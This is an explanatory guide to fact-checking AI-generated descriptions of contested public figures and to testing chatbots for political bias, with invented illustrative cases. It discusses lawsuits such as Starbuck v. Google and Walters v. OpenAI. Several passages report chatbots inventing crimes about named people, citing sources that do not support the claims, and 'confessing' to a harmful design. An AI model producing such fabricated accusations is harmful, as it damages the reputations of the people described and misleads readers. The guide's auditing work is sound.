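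3. *Open the cited page.* The checker reads the page itself, not the search engine's extract. For a quotation, the words have to match, and the sentences around them must not change the meaning.
4. *Ask whether the page supports this claim about this person.* The page has to be about the right Calder, which the checker confirms from details other than his name. It also has to support the claim at full strength, since "investigated" doesn't support "charged".

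Checking each claim separately matters most when one phrase mixes truth and error. James Keene, an American author, is suing Google over its AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of search results. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), Keene says that one overview mentioned a sentence for "a marijuana and weapons conspiracy", and that he never faced a weapons charge. A checker who treated the phrase as one claim could find a page that supports the marijuana part and approve the weapons part too.

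If a second model checks the description, it should get one claim and one page at a time, because the models in Pradhan and Goley's experiment usually missed an impossible statistic when it appeared among other sources.

### Errors to look for

Merging two people or two companies is probably the most dangerous error, because each detail can be true of one of them. In May 2026 a Munich court ruled against Google after an AI Overview linked two publishers to scams. According to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), the system had confused them with other companies, and none of the pages it cited connected the publishers to scams. Keene's case may be similar. He complains that Google described him as serving a life sentence, and he became known through his story of informing on a suspected serial killer who is serving one.

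A model can also report an allegation as a finding, and court documents make this mistake easy. Robby Starbuck, a conservative American activist, is suing Google over statements by its chatbots. Judge Adams (2026) warned in the background section of her ruling in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* that she would not always use words like "alleged" and did not mean to endorse his account. A model that read only one paragraph of that section could miss this warning and report his allegations as the court's conclusions.

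Another common risk is that a model will turn a critic's paraphrase into a quotation. If a critic writes that Calder thinks doctors are poisoning their patients, a model may put "poisoning" in quotation marks and attribute it to Calder. The checker can search Calder's essay for the word. Real quotations can also mislead when they are used in a different context. Adams wrote that Google's motion "does not force the Court to take a deep dive" into new legal issues. A Bloomberg story in Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), quoted the words from "force" onwards in a sentence about what the case, not the motion, may ultimately do.

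Models also invent sources, or cite real ones for things they don't contain. Keene alleges that Google attributed the life sentence to Wikipedia, although the Wikipedia article didn't mention one. A false citation is harder to notice than a missing one, because an accusation with "according to Wikipedia" next to it looks as if someone has already checked it.

Someone who checks only the claims on the page will miss the last error, which is leaving out a correction or an acquittal. "A prosecutor charged him with fraud in 2019" can be accurate even if a jury acquitted him in 2020. For every dispute in the description, the checker therefore also needs to search for an appeal, a verdict, a settlement or a published correction.

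### When the source is wrong

A claim can pass all four steps and still be false, because the check compares the description with a page, and the page may be wrong. The Bloomberg story reported that Starbuck's claims against Google concern Bard, an early chatbot. Google's spokesman had also said that they "mostly deal with" Bard errors from 2023, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*. A model could cite both for the sentence "Starbuck is suing over what Bard said about him". But Adams's opinion lists the 22 statements Starbuck is suing over, all from August to October 2025, more than a year after Google merged Bard into Gemini. The complaint cites the Bard episode mainly as evidence that Google knew about the problem.

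Original records also contain mistakes. In his amended complaint, Keene asks for at least $2.5 million on the first page and "$250.000.000" later.

A claim can also be true even if the page cited for it doesn't support it. According to The Decoder, the AI company Oumi analysed Google's AI Overviews for the *New York Times* and found that 91% of the answers were correct, but that the linked sources didn't back up 56% of the correct ones. So about half of all the answers were correct but couldn't be confirmed from the links. A checker should record separately whether a claim is true and whether its source supports it, and should require both for an accusation.

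### How researchers measure accuracy

Claim-by-claim checking became a standard research method in 2023, when Sewon Min and colleagues published FActScore. They asked models to write biographies, then split each one into short facts and counted the share that Wikipedia supported. ChatGPT scored 58%, and models did worse on people who are rarely mentioned online. Those models are long out of date, but many later tests have copied the method.

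Checking descriptions against Wikipedia also applies Wikipedia's standard of neutrality. A true statement that appears only in Calder's essays would count as unsupported, because Wikipedia's editors limit what they take from a person's own writing. A description that copied the article's emphasis on the dispute would get full marks. Many contested figures have no Wikipedia article, so descriptions of them can't be checked this way.

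*PolitNuggets* (Zhu, 2026) avoided part of this problem. The test covers more than 10,000 facts about the lives of 400 politicians, half of them American legislators and half cabinet ministers from other countries. Models searched the web in several languages and assembled each career from news archives and government records. Zhu built the answer key from what they found, after another model had checked each fact against the saved pages. Zhu used Wikipedia only to identify facts that were already well known, so that the score would reward new ones.

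The two systems in the table started from the politician's Wikipedia article. An event counted as right only if the role, organisation and years were correct. For the last column, the month and exact job title also had to be correct. That column shows F1, a score that is high only when a system both avoids errors and finds most of the facts.

| System | Politicians | Listed events that were right | Known events that it found | F1 with month and title |
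|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | American | 91% | 68% | 0.51 |
| Gemini Deep Research | Other countries | 89% | 58% | 0.49 |
| Grok-4-Fast | American | 89% | 70% | 0.50 |
| Grok-4-Fast | Other countries | 87% | 62% | 0.48 |

Both systems left things out far more often than they made things up. Grok-4-Fast did almost as well without the Wikipedia article, which is the most encouraging result for contested figures. Its F1 for events fell only from 0.768 to 0.766 for Americans and from 0.712 to 0.708 for the others, although it needed more searches. A model can evidently describe someone who has no article, at least if that person has held public office and so left more official records than a newsletter writer would.

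The share of known events that a system found probably overstates its coverage, because the answer key would omit any fact that every system missed. The checking model checked facts against the saved pages, so an error in those pages could end up in the key. Both systems date from 2025, and current ones may do better. PolitNuggets also counts every career event equally, although a wrong start date for a minister's job is a very different mistake from the ones that have led to lawsuits.

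### Starbuck's two lawsuits

Starbuck is known for online campaigns against companies' diversity programmes. In April 2025 he sued Meta, alleging that its chatbot had repeatedly told users he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Fortune reported that, according to the complaint, Meta let this continue for months after he objected, then removed his name from the chatbot's written answers. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, publicly apologised and said that the fix "didn't address the underlying problem".

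Starbuck and Meta settled the case in August 2025, so no court decided whether Meta had defamed him. He had asked for $5 million, and Meta declined to comment on any payment. Duffy reported in *Right-wing activist Robby Starbuck joins Meta as an AI advisor* that he also became an adviser to the company on political bias and false answers. The Bloomberg story's statement that he "later dropped the Meta case" is correct, but a reader who doesn't know about the settlement may conclude that he gave up.

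He sued Google in Delaware that October. Most of the 22 statements in the complaint accuse him of serious crimes or sexual misconduct, and he says that Google's AI invented them, along with sources for them. Google asked the court to dismiss the case, and on 24 July 2026 Adams refused. At this stage a Delaware judge has to accept the plaintiff's factual allegations and ask only whether he could possibly win. The ruling therefore contains hardly any findings about what happened:

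| Issue | What Starbuck alleges | What Adams decided |
|---|---|---|
| Are the statements false? | Google's AI made up all 22 | Nothing, though Google doesn't argue that they are true |
| Did other people read them? | Two strangers asked him about such claims, and the chatbot said 2.8 million users had received false statements about him | He has alleged enough, but may find it hard to prove |
| Did Google know? | He complained on X from December 2023, and Google's lawyers received letters in July and August 2025 | It is possible, but the court hasn't seen the letters |
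| Did Google intend it? | The chatbot said that Google had engineered it to harm people like him | The court won't rule this out before the two sides exchange evidence |

Google also assumed, for this motion only, that a chatbot's output can be defamatory, so that question is still open too.

The chatbot's confession is the weakest part of the complaint. Eugene Volokh, a law professor, argued in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025) that such "admissions" are not evidence of anything. Volokh is almost certainly right, since a model's account of its own design is no more reliable than its explanation of its word choice. Without finding the confession reliable, Adams held that throwing it out would mean drawing a conclusion in Google's favour, which the rules didn't allow yet.

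### What a public figure has to prove

Under American law, a public figure who sues for defamation has to prove "actual malice" with clear and convincing evidence. The term means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was, regardless of any ill will. When the defendant is a company, the plaintiff has to prove this about the people responsible for the publication. The model's state of mind, if it has one, doesn't count. Private individuals usually have to show only negligence, meaning a lack of reasonable care.

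This puts contested figures at a disadvantage, because a large audience helps make someone a public figure. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court found that Mark Walters was a public figure partly because his radio show drew 1.2 million listeners in each 15-minute segment. Calder, with 600,000 subscribers, would probably face the same standard, so he would find it harder to win a defamation case than a private person would.

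Walters lost his defamation case against OpenAI on 19 May 2025. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist, Fred Riehl, that a lawsuit accused Walters of embezzlement. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, sets out the court's three separate grounds for ruling against him. First, the claim hadn't misled Riehl, who had seen the warnings about errors and worked out within 90 minutes that it was false. Second, Walters didn't show that OpenAI had been careless, let alone malicious, and the court rejected his argument that releasing a chatbot known to make mistakes is negligent in itself. Third, he admitted that the answer had done him no harm. He also couldn't get punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction, as Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains.

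Google relied on *Walters* in Delaware, but Adams found that the cases were too different. The Georgia court had ruled after both sides had gathered evidence, and Walters never tried to rebut OpenAI's expert. Starbuck says that he warned Google before the 22 statements appeared. Delaware law also doesn't require him to prove that a reader believed the statements.

The two cases leave the value of disclaimers unsettled. The Georgia court counted OpenAI's warnings in its favor, and Goldman points out that if such warnings are enough, hardly any plaintiff can win. Adams postponed the question because she had no evidence of what Google's users saw. In Keene's case, a federal court in Illinois allowed part of the suit to proceed in September 2026, and Bot Mutiny reports that the court treated the presence of a disclaimer as a disputed fact. Keene, too, will have to prove actual malice.

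German courts have been tougher. Ordinary search engines in Germany are liable only after someone notifies them of an obvious violation, but *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that the Munich court treated the overview as Google's own content and held the company directly responsible. The court rejected Google's argument that users could check the links, since the overview read as a complete answer. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that the ruling is a temporary injunction and that Google planned to appeal. Germany's highest civil court may take up the issue first, in an appeal from a similar case in Hamm.

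Developers who want accurate descriptions need a stricter standard than any of these rulings sets. Under American law, a company can publish a ruinous falsehood about a public figure and owe no damages if nobody there knew it was false.

### Why 85% has to fail

Suppose a model writes a longer description of Calder with 20 claims. The checker finds support for 17. Two others contain trivial errors, a starting year for his newsletter that is off by one and a misspelled essay title. The last is a false claim that a court convicted him of fraud. The description scores 17 out of 20, or 85%. (All of this is invented.)

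A second description has 15 supported claims and five trivial errors, so it scores only 75%, but most people would rather be its subject. If the model added 20 true but unimportant claims to the first description, its score would rise to 37 out of 40, or 92.5%, without the crime being removed.

Giving the invented crime a heavier penalty only means that it takes more harmless facts to offset it. If it counted as ten errors, the score would fall to 59%, but another 100 harmless facts would bring it back up to 91%. Averaging over many people makes such errors even harder to see. In 1,000 descriptions of 20 claims each, an invented crime in one of every hundred descriptions would lower total accuracy by 0.05 percentage points.

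Serious accusations therefore need a rule of their own, which no number of correct claims can offset:

| Severity | Example | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | The wrong year for the first newsletter | The model corrects it, and it counts towards the score |
| Substantial | The study reports a 30% increase instead of 20% | The model has to correct it before anyone sees the description |
| Serious | A fraud conviction | The whole description fails unless the accusation meets the conditions below |

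An accusation is serious if it would make a reasonable reader think the person had committed a crime, abused someone or cheated in their work. The model can include one only if an original record, or at least two reports with separate evidence, supports it and the checker has matched the person by more than a name. The verb, such as "accused", "charged", "convicted" or "acquitted", has to fit the stage the case reached. Before including the accusation, the model also has to look for a later outcome and the person's reply, and it has to include whatever it finds.

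If the accusation fails any of these conditions, the model should delete it. Adding "allegedly" to an invented crime doesn't help, because nobody alleged it. The accusation that Calder made an error about the sleeping pill passes, because the checker can compare his essay with the study and the description includes his explanation.

The rule will keep out some true accusations, such as one that a single newspaper has reported on the word of unnamed witnesses, and people with something to hide will benefit. But readers can still find the newspaper's story, while someone a chatbot has falsely called a criminal may never learn who read the accusation.

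### Getting an error corrected

Anyone should be able to report a false claim, but the person described has the most reason to. In the European Union, data-protection law gives people the right to have a company correct inaccurate personal data about them. A useful complaint includes the question, the full answer, the date, the product and a document that contradicts the claim. A Google employee saw Starbuck's posts on X and tried to help, but two months later she wrote to him that she had failed and had resigned.

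The developer should investigate complaints rather than take the person's word, because people also object to accurate reports. If a complaint concerns a serious accusation and the checker can't find a record supporting the accusation, the developer should block it immediately and investigate afterwards. If there is a record, the accusation can stay up during the investigation.

Complaints also matter legally. In the Reason post *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI*, Volokh has argued that a company could be liable even to a public figure if it learns that its software keeps producing a specific falsehood and doesn't take prompt and reasonable steps to stop it. No American court has yet held a company liable on that basis in the cases described here.

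The right fix depends on where the error came from. If the search system found a bad page, the developer can exclude the page or correct the identity match that linked it to Calder. If the model produces the accusation with search off, the developer can add a filter that catches the claim in any wording, and remove the error from the next round of training data. Changing the standing instructions is quick, but models don't always follow them.

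Blocking the person's name is the crudest remedy. It stops the false accusation in answers that the filter catches, but it also removes everything true about the person and shuts a contested figure out of one more source. By Kaplan's own account, it didn't solve the problem at Meta.

An error can also recur after it seems to be fixed. The Munich court found that the false claims about the publishers could return even though Google was no longer showing them, because nothing prevented the system from generating them again. Keene says that he first complained in May 2025 and received a private apology, and that Google was still publishing false statements about him in September 2026, some of them new.

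The developer therefore has to repeat the original question many times. If the model still makes the accusation in one answer out of a hundred, a test of 50 answers will miss it about 60% of the time, and a test of 300 about 5%. The developer should also try other wordings, such as "Has Calder ever been in trouble with the law?", and other languages, with search on and off, in every product that uses the model. They should check that the true parts of the description are still there, and save the questions to run again whenever the model, its instructions or the search system changes.

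## Testing whether comparable figures are treated alike

A description of Calder, the invented writer, can pass every accuracy check and still be unfair. Suppose the model mentions his mistake about the sleeping pill but describes a newspaper columnist who made the same mistake without mentioning it. Both descriptions are accurate, so only comparing them would reveal the unequal treatment. A developer therefore has to test descriptions of many people together and decide beforehand what a fair result would look like.

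### Why equal sentiment is the wrong target

The simplest test scores how positive each description is, compares the averages for two groups, such as left-wing and right-wing writers, and treats any gap as bias. Bayer objected to Rozado's Wikipedia study on the grounds that a gap may reflect real differences in conduct, and this objection applies to chatbots too. If the people in one group made up more quotations or lost more fraud cases, the model could make the averages equal only by hiding some people's conduct or exaggerating others'.

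A better target is the same treatment for the same conduct. Suppose that a developer has a written definition of "conspiracy theorist", and that a model describes 100 writers whom the press shuts out and 100 whom it publishes and reviews. The figures are invented:

| | Shut out by the press | Accepted by the press |
|---|---|---|
| Writers who meet the definition | 40 | 20 |
| How many of them the model labels | 36 (90%) | 18 (90%) |
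| Writers who don't meet it | 60 | 80 |
| How many of them the model labels | 6 (10%) | 8 (10%) |
| Total labelled | 42 | 26 |

The model treats the two groups alike, even though the totals look unfair. In either group, anyone who meets the definition has a 90% chance of getting the label, and anyone who doesn't has a 10% chance. A developer who insisted on equal totals would have to remove correct labels from one group or add false ones to the other.

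Accepted writers could still object to this result, because the label "conspiracy theorist" is less reliable when the model applies it to them. It is right for 69% of the accepted writers who receive it (18 out of 26), compared with 86% of the excluded writers (36 out of 42). The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017, in work on predicting reoffending, that an imperfect method can't equalise all of these rates when the groups really differ, so the developer has to choose which to equalise. Equal chances for equal conduct seems the better choice here, because Calder can change what he writes but not what other newsletter writers do.

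Averages can also hide unfairness. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared the positions of 43 models on bills, court cases and survey questions with those of American politicians, judges and voters. Many models looked moderate overall only because strongly liberal positions on some topics cancelled out strongly conservative ones on others. Similarly, a model could describe excluded doctors too harshly and excluded comedians too favourably, yet show no gap on average.

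### Tests that take conduct into account

A matched pair is two people who are alike in reach, occupation and documented conduct but differ in either politics or standing with the press. If they differ in both, the tester won't know which difference the model responded to. A good partner for Calder would be a medical columnist at a national newspaper who has a similar readership and once overstated a study's findings. The tester asks the same question about both people, perhaps 50 times each, and compares the nouns and labels used, how much space the error gets, and whether the person's reply appears.

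Real people seldom make well-matched pairs for these tests. A tester who pairs Tucker Carlson with Don Lemon to check for political bias would have to compare the size of their audiences and what each has broadcast since leaving cable news, even though both were anchors who parted with their networks on the same day and moved online. There may also be no pair that differs only in press standing. In Turkey, for example, a journalist who lost a job for criticising the government may have no counterpart who shares those views and still works for a large outlet.

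A developer can run this test without finding a real counterpart by writing a file about an invented person and changing one fact in it. The file contains a few essays, the disputed study, some news articles and a reply. In one version, the person publishes a newsletter and no newspaper commissions them. In the other, they write a weekly column for a national paper. Everything else stays the same, so a consistent difference between the model's descriptions must come from that change. The developer can then restore the original file and change the person's politics instead, or swap the names of the outlets on the articles, as Khan's team did in its experiment on choosing news.

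This is the cleanest way to isolate exclusion from the press, but it is artificial. If a real columnist had made the same mistake, an editor would probably have printed a correction, and that correction would be in the file. The test also can't show what a model learned about real people in training or which pages a search would find.

A third method compares how often the model applies a label to people who meet the same written definition, as in the table above. The tester doesn't need to pair people, so the test can include those who are hard to match. Two or more coders read a sample of each person's work, with the name removed, and decide whether it meets the definition. The tester then compares label rates, both among people who meet the definition and among those who don't. This works for "conspiracy theorist" but not for "controversial", which has no definition that anyone could apply.

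### How the choice of pairs can decide the result

A tester who pairs Calder with a columnist who has never made a serious mistake will find that the model describes Calder more harshly. If the columnist once invented patients, the model will seem to favour Calder. Both columnists fit the description "a medical writer with a large readership", so a tester with a grievance could get the result they want without falsifying anything. Silent Lunch's comparison of Ben Shapiro with Mehdi Hasan is open to this objection because it matches them only on being political broadcasters.

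A less obvious flaw in matching on "documented conduct" is that some people receive more scrutiny than others. Newspapers have published 31 articles about Calder's dispute, while other papers may never have reported a columnist's mistakes. If the tester matches people by the number of errors critics have found, the columnists may have made more errors that nobody found, unless their editors caught most of them before publication. A model that treated both groups equally would then be too hard on the excluded writers. The tester can reduce this problem by checking the same number of randomly chosen claims from each person, perhaps 30, instead of relying on published accusations.

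It also helps if the tester publishes the matching rules and the list of pairs before anyone sees the model's answers, and lets a supporter and a critic of each person object to a pair. The analysis is worth rerunning under different rules, because readers need to know if the gap disappears when the tester matches people by audience instead of occupation.

### Studies that asked models about people

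Only a few of the best-known studies of political slant have asked models to describe people. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages. They first simply asked each model to describe the person, without hinting that this was a test. In a new conversation, they had the same model read its description and rate the writer's likely attitude to the person on a five-point scale from "very negative" to "very positive".

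American models answering in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models answering in Chinese. The Chinese models were more favourable to many Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini was warmer towards people associated with progressive causes, and xAI's Grok was warmer towards people associated with national sovereignty and centralised authority. A Chinese dissident could therefore get quite different descriptions depending on the model and the language of the question.

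The design leaves out people like Calder because it required a Wikipedia summary in all six official languages of the United Nations, which few newsletter writers have. Each model rated its own text, so a difference between two models could come from the descriptions or from the ratings. The researchers also didn't match people on conduct. They regard neutrality as something that each culture defines for itself, so they compared the models only with one another and didn't try to find out which was fair.

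Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to score the tone of what a range of models wrote about 290 public figures, including American presidents, senators, governors, Supreme Court justices and journalists, and leaders of other Western countries. Chatbots tended to write more positively about people on the left, and their tone varied more for people on the right. The gap was much smaller in models without post-training. But Rozado averaged the scores by political side without matching the people on conduct, so this study has the same weakness as the Wikipedia one.

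Both studies tested models that their developers have since replaced, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the scores are out of date, but the methods are still useful. Buyl and colleagues published their code and data, and a tester could run the same questions on a current model, use a separate judge, and add contested figures who have no Wikipedia article.

A newer audit used ordinary people's accounts. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes how 160 Americans in five states asked ChatGPT the same questions, including some about Senate candidates' positions, just before the November midterms. Each participant asked every question twice with the chatbot's memory on and twice with it off. The two answers without memory showed how much ChatGPT varies by chance, so the researchers could subtract that variation from the effect of memory.

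With memory on, the answers moved slightly towards the participant's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, since the researchers found no substantial difference in tone or sources. The results are preliminary, but they point to a problem with testing on a blank account. If Calder's admirers get a slightly kinder description and his critics a slightly harsher one, the average could still look fair.

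None of these studies compared people the press excludes with similar people it accepts, so none can separate the effect of exclusion from the effect of politics.

### Tests that asked about policies

Most other evaluations ask about taxes, abortion or immigration. For the *Washington Post*, Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, had models answer political questions in no more than 30 words, then marked by hand whether each answer gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026) gives the shares for four companies, and The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* names the versions:

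| Model | Left-leaning only | Both | Right-leaning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 17% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 27% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 93% | 0% |

OpenAI and Google said they couldn't reproduce the one-sided answers, and Anthropic objected that Claude normally has more room for context. The word limit probably did make the answers more one-sided, but Gemini gave both sides within it. But two-sided answers aren't always better. Gemini was also the only model to offer an argument for using the US military to conquer territory for its resources. A test that rewards every two-sided answer would also reward a description of Calder that presented his wrong figure as a matter of opinion.

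OpenAI did much better in a Swedish test. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) covers about 148,000 texts that six models wrote on 107 issues before Sweden's election. The models were mostly near the middle of Swedish politics, and OpenAI's stood out for neutral, balanced texts. Grok clearly deviated on migration, crime and gender. The two tests don't contradict each other, because they used different issues, tasks and lengths, but a company could truthfully quote whichever suited it.

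Schaul took the questions from an earlier survey by researchers at Stanford and Dartmouth. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans made 180,126 judgements of the answers that 24 models gave to 30 questions. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports more cautiously that people saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Respondents rated Google's models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted, and Schaul's test a year later put the two companies in the same positions.

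A short instruction to be neutral reduced the slant that people perceived, particularly among Republicans. That is more encouraging than Khan's finding that telling models to ignore their preconceptions about news outlets made little difference. But the survey measured perceptions, and people can perceive a slant in a true statement.

Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues (2026) looked beyond the United States in *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics*. Experts scored eight free chatbots from 1 to 5 on about two topics in each of 15 countries, including the caste system in India and political corruption in Spain. Country averages for neutral wording ranged from 3.75 to 4.69. Scores for balance, meaning fair coverage of the relevant sides, were lower, at 3.38 for Peru and 3.50 for France and India. On French political extremism, several chatbots focused on the far right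 and gave less attention to the far left, Islamist networks or state overreach.

The difference between the two scores matters for contested figures because an answer can sound neutral and still leave out a whole side, which a sentiment test would miss. The study tested chatbots from 2025 on topics rather than people, although one Indonesian topic was nearly about a person. It was titled "Jokowi clinging to power", using the nickname of former president Joko Widodo, and it shows how a test's wording can favor one side before any chatbot has answered.

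### The companies' own scores

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test built from 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. One request in a pair might be for an essay supporting a Democratic healthcare policy, and the other for an essay supporting the Republican one. A Claude model grades whether both requests got help of similar depth and quality. In November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

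Newer Claude models score higher. In 2026 Anthropic reported 98.3% for Claude Mythos 5.1 without standing instructions, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. The improvement came from requests for funny stories with a political message and requests to persuade the user, which have little to do with describing a person. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rated it slightly more even-handed than Opus 5.

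Anthropic's even-handedness score had reached 99% for three 5.5 models by October, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). The site, which is run largely by software, could not find how many prompt pairs the score was based on or what graded them. It ran 36 pairs through two Claude models, and an outside judge rated them even-handed on 34 to 36. Thirty-six pairs are too few to check a score of 99%, since a model that is even-handed only 95% of the time would still have about a one-in-six chance of getting them all right.

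The same design would work for people. A tester could ask for the strongest cases for and against Calder, do the same for the columnist, and check whether all four answers are equally detailed and well supported. That would test whether the model will argue both sides, but the tester would still have to check separately what it writes when someone just asks who Calder is.

OpenAI's test pays more attention to how the user phrases the question. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, each in five versions from emotionally liberal to emotionally conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers for five faults:

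- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's political language
- giving political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side
- refusing to answer without good reason

On a scale from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), the older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and GPT-5 scored about 30% lower. Emotional liberal questions made the answers worse than emotional conservative ones did.

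OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to real users showed any political bias. Most of those answers had nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political ones must be higher. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) puts the share of American Claude conversations that touch on politics or social issues at 5.75%. If ChatGPT's share were similar, fewer than about 0.17% of its political answers would show bias, which is still very low. But OpenAI left out answers that used web search, and many people who ask about a contested figure will get that kind of answer.

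### Who judges the answers

The studies used very different judges, which accounts for some of the disagreement between them:

| Study | What the models were asked about | Who judged |
|---|---|---|
| Buyl and colleagues | People | Each model judged its own text |
| Rozado | People, in the part on sentiment | One OpenAI model |
| Algorithms+Elections Project | Candidates, the administration, voting advice and local news | Models from two companies |
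| Schaul | Policies | A reporter, with a model as a check |
| Polarization Research Lab | Policies | 10,007 members of the public |
| Dragomir and colleagues | Topics in 15 countries | Experts |
| Anthropic | Policies | A Claude model, checked with GPT-5 |
| OpenAI | Policies and culture | An OpenAI model |

Models are cheap and fairly consistent judges. Anthropic found that its Claude grader agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of the pairs it checked, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on only 85%. But two models trained on much the same text can agree and both be wrong. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) found that models often classified neutral news articles as left-leaning, and that they recognised 19.2% of far-left material but only 2.0% of far-right material. A judge that misclassified neutral text in this way would find a left-wing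 slant in descriptions that had none.

Judges can also reward the wrong thing. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them sounded helpful but hadn't done what the user asked. A judge could similarly pass an inoffensive sentence about Calder that leaves out his ideas.

A developer can avoid much of this by asking the judge narrow questions instead of "Is this biased?" The judge can easily check whether a political adjective appears, whether the person's reply is included, and how many words the dispute takes up. The tester should hide the person's name and press standing from the judge as far as possible. The tester should also give the judge the same description twice, with only "left-wing" and "right-wing" swapped. If its score for loaded wording changes, the judge is adding its own bias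 to the results.

Human panels have limitations too. The experts in the 15-country study noticed omissions of laws, scandals and court cases that most people would have overlooked. But experts are often academics or journalists, and many contested figures built their audience by attacking those professions. Members of the public are more representative, but they can't tell what is missing from a description of a writer they have never heard of.

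Supporters and critics know the work, and both have a reason to complain. Stray's test uses their approval to find a wording that both sides can accept. For a comparison of pairs, it is probably better to let them point out errors and omissions but leave the decision to people who don't know which figure the press excludes. Calder himself could list mistakes but shouldn't decide how much space they get.

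### What the US government asks for

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order requiring the language models that federal agencies buy to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Truth-seeking includes giving accurate answers and admitting uncertainty. Ideological neutrality means that models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see that they are there. The order covers only government purchases, but companies have good reason to care about bias in the models they sell to the public too. Fortune (2025) reported that complaints about bias had become a serious business risk for them.

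The order didn't explain how to measure neutrality. Andy Hall, one of the researchers behind the Stanford and Dartmouth survey, made this complaint in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* and warned that such a mandate could become censorship. The White House budget office's December 2025 guidance relies mainly on paperwork. Agencies must get an acceptable use policy, a technical summary such as a model card, user instructions, and a way for users to report bad answers. They can ask for more, including bias test results, but the guidance doesn't prescribe a particular test or passing score.

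A company could therefore submit scores like Anthropic's or OpenAI's without testing how its model describes any living person. The word "deliberately" also limits the order's reach. If a model calls excluded writers "right-wing" more often because it learned this from newspapers, it would be hard to show that the developer intended it.

### A test with 100 pairs

Suppose that a developer assembles 100 matched pairs, each with one figure whom the press excludes and one whom it accepts. The model describes everyone 50 times, and the developer records whether a political adjective appears in most of the answers. It does for 62 of the excluded figures and 41 of the accepted ones. (All of these figures are invented.)

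| | Accepted partner gets an adjective | Accepted partner doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded figure gets an adjective | 32 pairs | 30 pairs |
| Excluded figure doesn't | 9 pairs | 29 pairs |

The gap is 21 percentage points. In 61 pairs the model treated both people the same way, so all the evidence about direction comes from the other 39. If press standing made no difference, those 39 should split roughly evenly, but they split 30 to 9. The uncertainty also depends on them:

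> standard error = √(30 + 9 − (30 − 9)² / 100) / 100 ≈ 5.9 percentage points
>
> 95% interval = 21 ± 1.96 × 5.9, or about 9 to 33 points

McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results, compares the two kinds of unequal pair:

> (30 − 9)² / (30 + 9) = 441 / 39 ≈ 11.3

A value above 3.84 would come up by chance less than 5% of the time, and a value of 11.3 less than once in 1,000 tests. The developer can be confident that the model uses political adjectives more often for the excluded figures in pairs like these, but only if they chose to count adjectives before looking at the answers. Someone who tried 20 measures could expect about one to pass the 5% threshold by luck.

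The result doesn't show that exclusion caused the gap. Suppose the developer forgot to match the pairs on politics, so that 80 of the excluded figures were right-wing but only 20 of the accepted ones were. If the model used an adjective for 69% of right-wing figures and 34% of left-wing ones, regardless of press standing, the expected totals would still be 62 and 41. To rule this out, the developer needs pairs with the same politics, and enough of them on the left, on the right and outside party politics to check each group separately. Changing only the person's press standing in an otherwise fixed file of evidence would test the cause more directly.

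The gap doesn't show which group the model describes badly, either. The 62 excluded figures may all be open campaigners whose readers would want to know their politics, in which case the model should add political adjectives to its descriptions of the accepted figures. It could just as well be inserting politics into descriptions of cookery writers. The count also treats "conservative" and "far-right" as equal, although most people would much rather be called the first. And if the developer ran the test with search on, the adjectives could come from the pages the model read, so the developer needs to repeat the test with search off before deciding what to fix.

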